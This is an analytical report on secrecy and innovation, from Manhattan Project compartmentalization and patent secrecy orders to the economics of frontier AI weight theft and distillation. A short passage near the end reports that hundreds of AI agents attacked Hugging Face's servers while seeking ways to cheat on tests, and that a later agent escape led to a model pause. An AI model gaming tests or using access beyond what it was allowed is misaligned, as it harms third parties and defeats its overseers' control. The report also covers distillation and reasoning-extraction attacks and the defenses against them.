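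### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and made compartmentalization a central part of its security, according to AIP's *Manhattan Project*. A worker's job usually determined what they could know. Construction workers, metallurgical workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and received information only on a "need-to-know" basis, according to the Nuclear Museum. Leading scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

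Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was more open. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave frequent lectures, open to anyone with a white badge, on the project's progress and unsolved problems. Designing the bomb required physicists, chemists and explosives experts to solve problems that affected one another's work. A chemist who didn't know what the physicists were struggling with couldn't tell which of his results would help them. This openness was less risky because the people who knew the most lived together on an isolated, guarded site and the army censored their mail.

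Even so, security caused conflict. Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, resigned within weeks, partly because of the security rules.

The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the army recruited young technicians to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the atomic bomb, they solved nine problems in three months, which is nine times as fast. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm, and said they began to invent better methods themselves. But he had also taken over the group, and it had started running several problems through the machines at once, so the ninefold gain can't be attributed to ending the secrecy alone.

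Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. At Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that produced uranium for the bomb, workers stored uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Feynman recalled that Los Alamos had to send him to explain the danger.

It is hard to say how much compartmentalization delayed the project as a whole. Szilard argued after the war that it had slowed the work, but he had clashed with Groves over it, and there was no similar project without such rules to compare it with. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that histories have emphasized the scientists' performance, while Groves saw their work as one of many crucial components. If the factories needed until July to produce enough material, finishing the design in June instead of March would not have delayed the bomb.

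Openness at Los Alamos also left secrets exposed to spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what he could reveal, but it might also have kept him and his colleagues from solving the problems they were assigned.

### Whether employees cooperate

How well secrecy works depends on the employees who keep the secrets. The management researcher David Hannah distinguishes access restrictions, which keep employees away from information, from handling procedures, which control what they may do with information they already have. At HP Labs, the computers without a network connection were an access restriction, while the tags in the source code were closer to a handling procedure. Access restrictions seem more likely to keep useful ideas from colleagues, while handling procedures seem more likely to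 cause delays.

Employees may follow confidentiality rules because they fear punishment or because they consider the rules right. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* calls these the command-and-control and self-regulatory approaches. The difference matters in research because managers can't monitor most conversations between scientists. Everyone interviewed at HP Labs said the lab relied mainly on shared norms, with audits and legal action as backup.

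Restrictions may weaken those norms if employees take them as a sign of distrust. Michael Slepian, who studies the psychology of secrecy, told Columbia Business School that some employees experience even necessary secrets as a betrayal. They may then put in less effort and be less willing to speak up about problems. In a laboratory, they might not report a flawed experiment. He says employees are more understanding when leaders explain why they can't share something.

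Secrecy also affects the people who know the secrets. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) describes how organizational secrets create a social divide between the people who must keep them and everyone else. But being trusted with a secret can give people a sense of purpose, according to *Office Confidential* (Harrison, 2024). The overall effect on research could therefore depend on how many people know the secret. If 20 of 200 scientists know about a project, the company may motivate those 20 but lose the goodwill of some of the other 180.

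### Wartime secrecy orders

The best evidence on the harm secrecy does comes from inventions that the US government kept secret. From July 1940, the patent office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. An order suspended the patent application, and applicants who disclosed the invention without permission eventually faced up to two years in prison. Applicants couldn't appeal an order, but they could offer the invention to the government.

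Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during World War II, or one for roughly every 25 patent applications. The orders covered technologies such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

Officials tended to choose the most important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with other patents would make secrecy look good for innovation. Patents that had been secret later received over 50% more citations than the average patent. Gross therefore compared inventions that were secret for different lengths of time. A secrecy order delayed the patent by about 2.5 years for applications filed in 1940, but caused little or no delay for those filed in 1945. If secrecy reduces later invention, secret patents from 1940 should have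 done worse than those from 1945, relative to other patents of the same type and year.

Among inventors and companies that had no contract with the government's wartime research office, Gross found that secret patents from 1945 were 12.9 percentage points more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940, relative to similar patents that weren't secret. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 22 points. The difference came mainly from citations by patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause later inventors to forget the originals.

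Companies with government research contracts showed no such effect. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so secrecy may do less damage if the people most likely to build on an invention can still see it. But these companies also had government funding and a guaranteed customer, which could have kept the work going even without more sharing. Across all companies, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

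Citations are also an imperfect record of who learned from whom. Patent examiners added most of them in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were similar, but not that one inventor had read the other's patent. Patents began to list citations only in 1947, so the data miss follow-on inventions patented before then.

### Lost sales and abandoned fields

Secrecy orders also seem to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The evidence covers one company, and Du Pont or its competitors may have sold other products that did the same job.

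Some companies stopped patenting in the affected fields. Gross's estimates imply that, between the early 1930s and the late 1940s, a company's chance of patenting in a field fell by about 27 percentage points more if nearly all its wartime applications in that field had been ordered secret than if almost none had. The estimated difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after the government had lifted most of the orders. The effect was much larger among companies with fewer than 20 patents before 1940.

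The way Gross measured secrecy may explain part of this. A company with a single wartime application has a secrecy rate of 100% if the government suppressed it, while a company with 20 applications and one secrecy order has a rate of 5%. The company with one application may be more likely to stop patenting even without a secrecy order.

The companies may also have kept inventing in secret, and their size doesn't show whether they cut research or just stopped patenting it. Gross thinks they did less research, because small companies responded most and Png found that large companies were the most likely to replace patents with secrecy. But Ganglmair and Reimers found the largest shift away from process patents among individuals and small firms.

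The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret, though other wartime security measures probably helped. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than words from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped.

### Inventions suppressed since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made secrecy orders a permanent part of American patent law. They are now rare, with 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Each lasts a year, but the government can renew it.

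de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, estimate that these orders reduce follow-on inventions by 40% while they are in force. Nobody can cite an invention that is still secret, so they looked at the older patents it built on. Suppose two similar radar patents each have three citations by 1985. That year, one new invention builds on the first patent and the government suppresses it, while another builds on the second and becomes public. If the first radar patent receives six more citations over the next four years and the second receives ten, the estimated effect of secrecy is a 40% reduction.

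The study compared 1,313 older patents linked to secret inventions with 3,176 others from the same technology class and year that had as many citations before the order. The reduction persisted after the government lifted the orders, which had lasted 4.1 years on average. A measure based on the similarity of patent texts gave consistent results. In an earlier version, de Rassenfosse and colleagues reported that the effect was particularly strong for people far away, perhaps because those nearby could still learn something through informal contact.

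The government may have suppressed inventions in fields where military contractors were already doing more classified work. Patenting would then have fallen even without the orders. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar fall among companies outside the defense industry, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect.

Ordinary trade secrets probably reduce follow-on invention by less than 40%, because a company with a trade secret can usually still sell the product, and competitors can take it apart. An inventor under a government secrecy order may not be able to sell anything. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* describes an inventor named Geer whose method for tracking stealth aircraft was under an order for a decade. He received a patent in 2011 but says he had lost his chance to market the idea. Steven Aftergood of the Federation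 of American Scientists, who follows such cases, says most of the inventions are fairly mundane, so the total cost to the economy may be small.

### How to measure the cost

None of these studies measured how much research an organization completed before and after it restricted access among colleagues. The evidence from secrecy orders concerns outsiders who lost access to an invention, and it comes only from patents, citations and product catalogs. The evidence on secrecy among colleagues consists mostly of interviews and recollections, along with data on how companies connect their computer systems.

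A good test would need a company that runs many similar projects and is willing to tighten access in a randomly chosen set of them. Researchers would record how long each project took, how often teams repeated each other's experiments and how many people left. Outside experts could rate the results without knowing which projects had tighter access. Patent counts would be as misleading here as in studies of trade secret law.

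The test would also have to be large. Suppose projects take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of four months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown, the company would need about 175 projects in each group. It would need more projects if restricting one also slowed others that relied on its results, since it would then have to restrict whole departments instead of single projects. Few companies run that many comparable projects, and those that do may not want to risk slowing half of them.

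Even a test of that size might provide little evidence about the benefits of compartmentalization. If 1% of projects leaked each year, the company could expect fewer than two leaks in each group, too few to show whether the restrictions had prevented any.

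## Frontier AI training under the risk of weight theft

AI developers face the same choice between openness and secrecy, and a single leak could harm them more than it would most companies. Model weights are stored as files, so someone can copy them and leave the originals in place. No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Predictions of how such a theft would affect training therefore rely on smaller thefts, what developers have done so far, and comparisons with other industries.

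### What thieves have taken

Weights are the most useful thing to steal, because a thief with enough chips can run the copied model right away. A thief who takes the training data or the algorithms, meaning the code and methods for training, still has to pay for a training run, though the stolen material may make the run cheaper or the model better. A competitor can also copy a model without breaking in, by sending it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, which developers call distillation.

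The best-known leak of model weights was of Meta's Llama in 2023. Meta was already giving the model to approved researchers, so it lost control of the model but did not lose sales.

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved hardware and software for training models. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than two thousand pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, these pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not mention model weights.

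While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it," according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

The judge later acquitted Ding of economic espionage because prosecutors had not shown that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). For the trade secret thefts, the judge sentenced him on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Federal guidelines base theft sentences largely on the victim's loss, so the low range suggests that the court could not establish a large loss to Google.

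Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) dates the sanctions to October.

Google intended some of the stolen chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. A Chinese startup could not have taken Google's cloud customers, and Google might have lost far more if Amazon had obtained the same files.

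Hackers have also reached developers' internal discussions and code. In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's Slack channels and took details about GPT-4, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository, which OpenAI says doesn't contain model weights. That October, the startup Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models, while Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Security companies carried out both 2026 break-ins, which are evidence that a thief could get in but not that one did.

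In October, prosecutors also charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. None of these cases clearly involved training data.

### Copying through distillation

Developers report far more distillation than theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

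In September, three US security agencies accused six China-based companies of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

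Outsiders can't verify most of these claims. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, rests largely on anonymous sources and statements from American developers. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips, so it has an incentive to emphasize how much its Chinese competitors depend on Claude.

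It is also unclear whether distillation is misappropriation. Reverse engineering is legal, and questioning a model to learn how it works is similar. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models. Fortune (2026) treats the line between illicit copying and standard industry practice as disputed. The use of fake accounts strengthens the developers' case, but the developers' allegations mainly concern breaches of service agreements, and no court has ruled on them. American restrictions could also provoke retaliation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

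A developer's incentive to train depends less on how the law labels the copying than on how much business the copy takes. Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original, and the copier still has to pay for training. OpenAI tested how much its models' hidden reasoning helps a copier. It trained two versions of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version's training data included the exact reasoning, and the other's included only the summaries of it that ordinary users get.

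The first version usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous hacking skills, but the experiment suggests that a copier willing to train for longer can do well without seeing the reasoning.

### The case that theft would deter training

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who helps companies guard against espionage, argues in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that theft drives innovators out of whole industries. After China acquires a technology, he says, state subsidies push down the price and the original innovators leave the market. Applied to AI, the argument is that a developer has to charge enough to recover the cost of training, while a thief only has to cover the cost of running the model. If the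 thief can always undercut the developer, the developer has no reason to pay to train the next model.

His clearest example is American Superconductor, which made control software for wind turbines. In 2011, one of its employees passed the source code to its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel. American Superconductor lost over $1 billion in market value and shrank from more than 900 employees to fewer than 300.

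The Sinovel case is a good comparison for weight theft because the stolen file contained much of what the company sold. But Sinovel provided over 70% of the company's revenue and stopped paying as soon as it had the code. An AI developer with many customers would probably lose them more gradually.

Lyons's other examples are weaker. Hackers had access to the telecom company Nortel for nearly a decade, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2009, but it could have failed for other reasons. He also cites a book that attributes the end of Apple's self-driving car program partly to espionage. Apple had no car on sale, so the thefts didn't take revenue from the program, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced Apple's decision to end it.

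### When a training run stops paying

Deciding whether to start a training run is similar to deciding whether to run the drug trial in the first section. Suppose, using invented figures, that a run costs $5 billion and the model would earn $15 billion without theft. The run is profitable if the expected loss from theft is less than $10 billion, or two-thirds of those earnings. If there is a 50% chance of a theft that would eliminate all the earnings, the expected loss is $7.5 billion, so the developer should still go ahead.

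The share of a model's earnings lost to theft depends on who gets the copy. Suppose the model earns $1.25 billion a month for a year. If a foreign developer starts selling the copy after three months and takes half of the remaining earnings, the loss is $5.6 billion. If a direct rival starts selling it after one month and takes 80% of the remaining earnings, the loss is $11 billion.

The damage from weight theft also depends on how soon other models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say China is closing its gap with the US by embracing open models.

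Suppose open models halve the developer's earnings after four months, whether or not anyone steals the weights. In that case, the model is worth $10 billion, and a stolen copy does no further damage after the fourth month.

| | No comparable open model for a year | Comparable open models after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Value without theft | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Share lost if a foreign developer gets the copy | 38% | 6% |
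| Share lost if a direct rival gets the copy | 73% | 30% |
| Expected loss at which training stops paying | 67% | 50% |

The risk of theft stops the training run in only one of the four cases, when a direct rival gets the stolen weights and no open model follows for a year. Even then, the chance of theft must be above 91% to stop the run.

Open models reduce the damage from theft only because the developer has already lost that money to them. They also leave the developer with a smaller profit, which theft can more easily turn into a loss. If open models arrive after four months, a training run that costs $9.5 billion would make a small profit without theft and a small loss if the foreign developer were certain to get the stolen copy.

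Some open models may have caught up quickly because their makers distilled closed ones. If so, the table understates the total harm from copying, because it counts the $5 billion lost to open models as unavoidable.

A developer can also make a training run smaller, which a drug company can't do with a trial. Even a risk of theft far too low to justify canceling a run might lead the developer to spend somewhat less on it.

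### Why developers might reorganize instead

The argument that developers would keep training is that falling behind rivals would also lose them money. If skipping the $5 billion run would let rivals take $5 billion of the developer's existing profits, training would leave the developer no worse off than skipping it, even if a thief were certain to take everything the new model would earn. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, claims it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

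A developer in that position would try to make theft less likely. In the year-long case above, a 20% chance that the foreign developer gets the copy means an expected loss of about $1.1 billion. Halving that chance would reduce the expected loss by about $560 million for a single model, enough to pay for a large security team.

But competition can also discourage security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. If a developer's lead is only four months, a security rule that delays a release by two weeks uses up about an eighth of it. The competition that keeps companies training could therefore also keep them from reorganizing as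 much as the risk of theft justifies.

### Spending since the known thefts

Developers have kept investing despite the copying they report. Two months after accusing the three Chinese developers, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It later agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

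Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but thezvi explains that this came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which had become more valuable. Anthropic still had about $131 billion on hand. It therefore differs from the espionage victims that seem to have cut research because they were short of money.

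Google also kept training after Ding's arrest in 2024. In October 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a widely used index of AI performance, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. The same post mentions a $63 billion debt deal that Anthropic made to get more chips. The deal is weak evidence that Anthropic isn't worried about leaks. Companies that fear leaks tend to borrow less, but a developer that needs chips to keep up may have little choice but to borrow.

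Investors also value these companies highly. thezvi reports in *AI #193* that OpenAI struggled to raise money in November but still got a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The risk of theft can reduce a developer's investment even while that investment is rising. Suppose growing demand leads a developer to increase its training budget from $10 billion to $30 billion, but it would have chosen $33 billion without the risk of theft. The risk has reduced its budget by about 9%. Economists usually estimate such effects by comparing affected firms with unaffected ones, but every frontier developer is a target.

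The computing deals are also an imperfect measure of research, because developers use the same chips to serve customers. No known theft has involved a frontier model's weights, so the spending figures can't show how a developer would respond to such a theft.

Anthropic warns investors about this risk in its IPO filing, which mentions hackers working for foreign states, applicants who use false identities to get hired and employees who share data under pressure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Like the cyber warnings in other companies' annual reports, this list doesn't indicate how likely Anthropic thinks a theft is.

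### Security changes since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, with its Claude Opus 4 model to make the weights harder to steal. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in just over two hours at a gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days, which gives the company more time to notice. Anthropic's main stated concern was that someone could use the model to help make weapons, and it might have spent less on security if it had considered only its profits.

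In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products, moved some technology to offline computers, and begun scanning fingerprints at some office doors. OpenAI had sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had built the model through distillation, but restricting employees' access does not prevent distillation, so OpenAI was probably also worried about insiders and hackers.

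The restrictions had gaps. The Indian Express reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

AI developers took several measures in 2026 in direct response to distillation. Anthropic built systems to detect suspicious patterns of questions and tightened its checks on the kinds of accounts that copiers used most. It says early evidence suggests that new safeguards cut copiers' data collection by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says that one automated attack recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time from the version the company released in November.

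These are the companies' own figures. One company's defenses may also move the problem to another. Anonymous sources cited by International Business Times UK say that Anthropic's defenses pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI.

Other changes followed incidents with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In July 2026, the public learned that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been looking for ways to cheat on tests, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. After another escape on September 20, OpenAI paused its most advanced model until it could fix the problem, according to thezvi's *What Also Happened*. No developer is known to have paused a model because of theft.

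In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. This came after both the attack on Hugging Face and Hacktron's break-in, and it could have been a response to either, since stronger internal controls help against both agents and thieves.

### How far the earlier cases apply

Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, and the models named in the US agencies' warning come from only four American developers. Espionage victims in concentrated industries kept up their research, but this finding came from splitting a small sample. It may also apply less well to AI developers, because cheap open models expose them to more price competition than their small number suggests.

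AI models also become obsolete quickly, which protects a company from slow copying but not from a thief who has the weights and can start using the model the same day. The thief must steal again when the next model comes out, though, as MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new release suggests.

Stolen algorithms may stay useful longer than stolen weights. A method that cuts training costs by a fifth would save a rival $1 billion on every $5 billion training run.

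A set of weights is also much closer to a finished product than most stolen secrets. East German engineers with Western chip designs still lacked the machines and experience to make the chips. Multinationals in China protected their research by giving each laboratory work that was of little use without the rest. An AI developer can divide up training work in the same way, but the finished weights combine the results in one file. In this respect, theft could harm AI developers more than the earlier studies suggest.

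A thief needs a lot of computing power to take many customers from a model's developer. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available. A thief with a hundredth of that capacity could use a stolen model for its own research or for hacking, but could serve relatively few customers. If the thief published the weights, its shortage of chips would no longer matter, because anyone with enough chips could run the model.

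Delay probably hurts AI developers more than it hurt most victims of espionage. A sprinkler company that postpones a new product for a year may lose some sales, while an AI developer could fall behind even the open models. AI developers are therefore less likely to halt training completely than the earlier cases suggest, but careful security also does them more harm when it slows their work.

The risk of theft may also rise faster than it did in other industries, because AI makes hacking easier. The Hacktron researchers used one of Anthropic's models to get into OpenAI. The size and complexity of OpenAI's code repository may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them.

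A developer's losses from theft don't include the harm that a stolen model does to others. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and lead to $4 billion in damage from cyberattacks on other companies. A security measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to the developer and $500 million to the developer and those companies combined. If the measure costs $200 million, a developer that considers only its profits won't buy it and would keep training without it.
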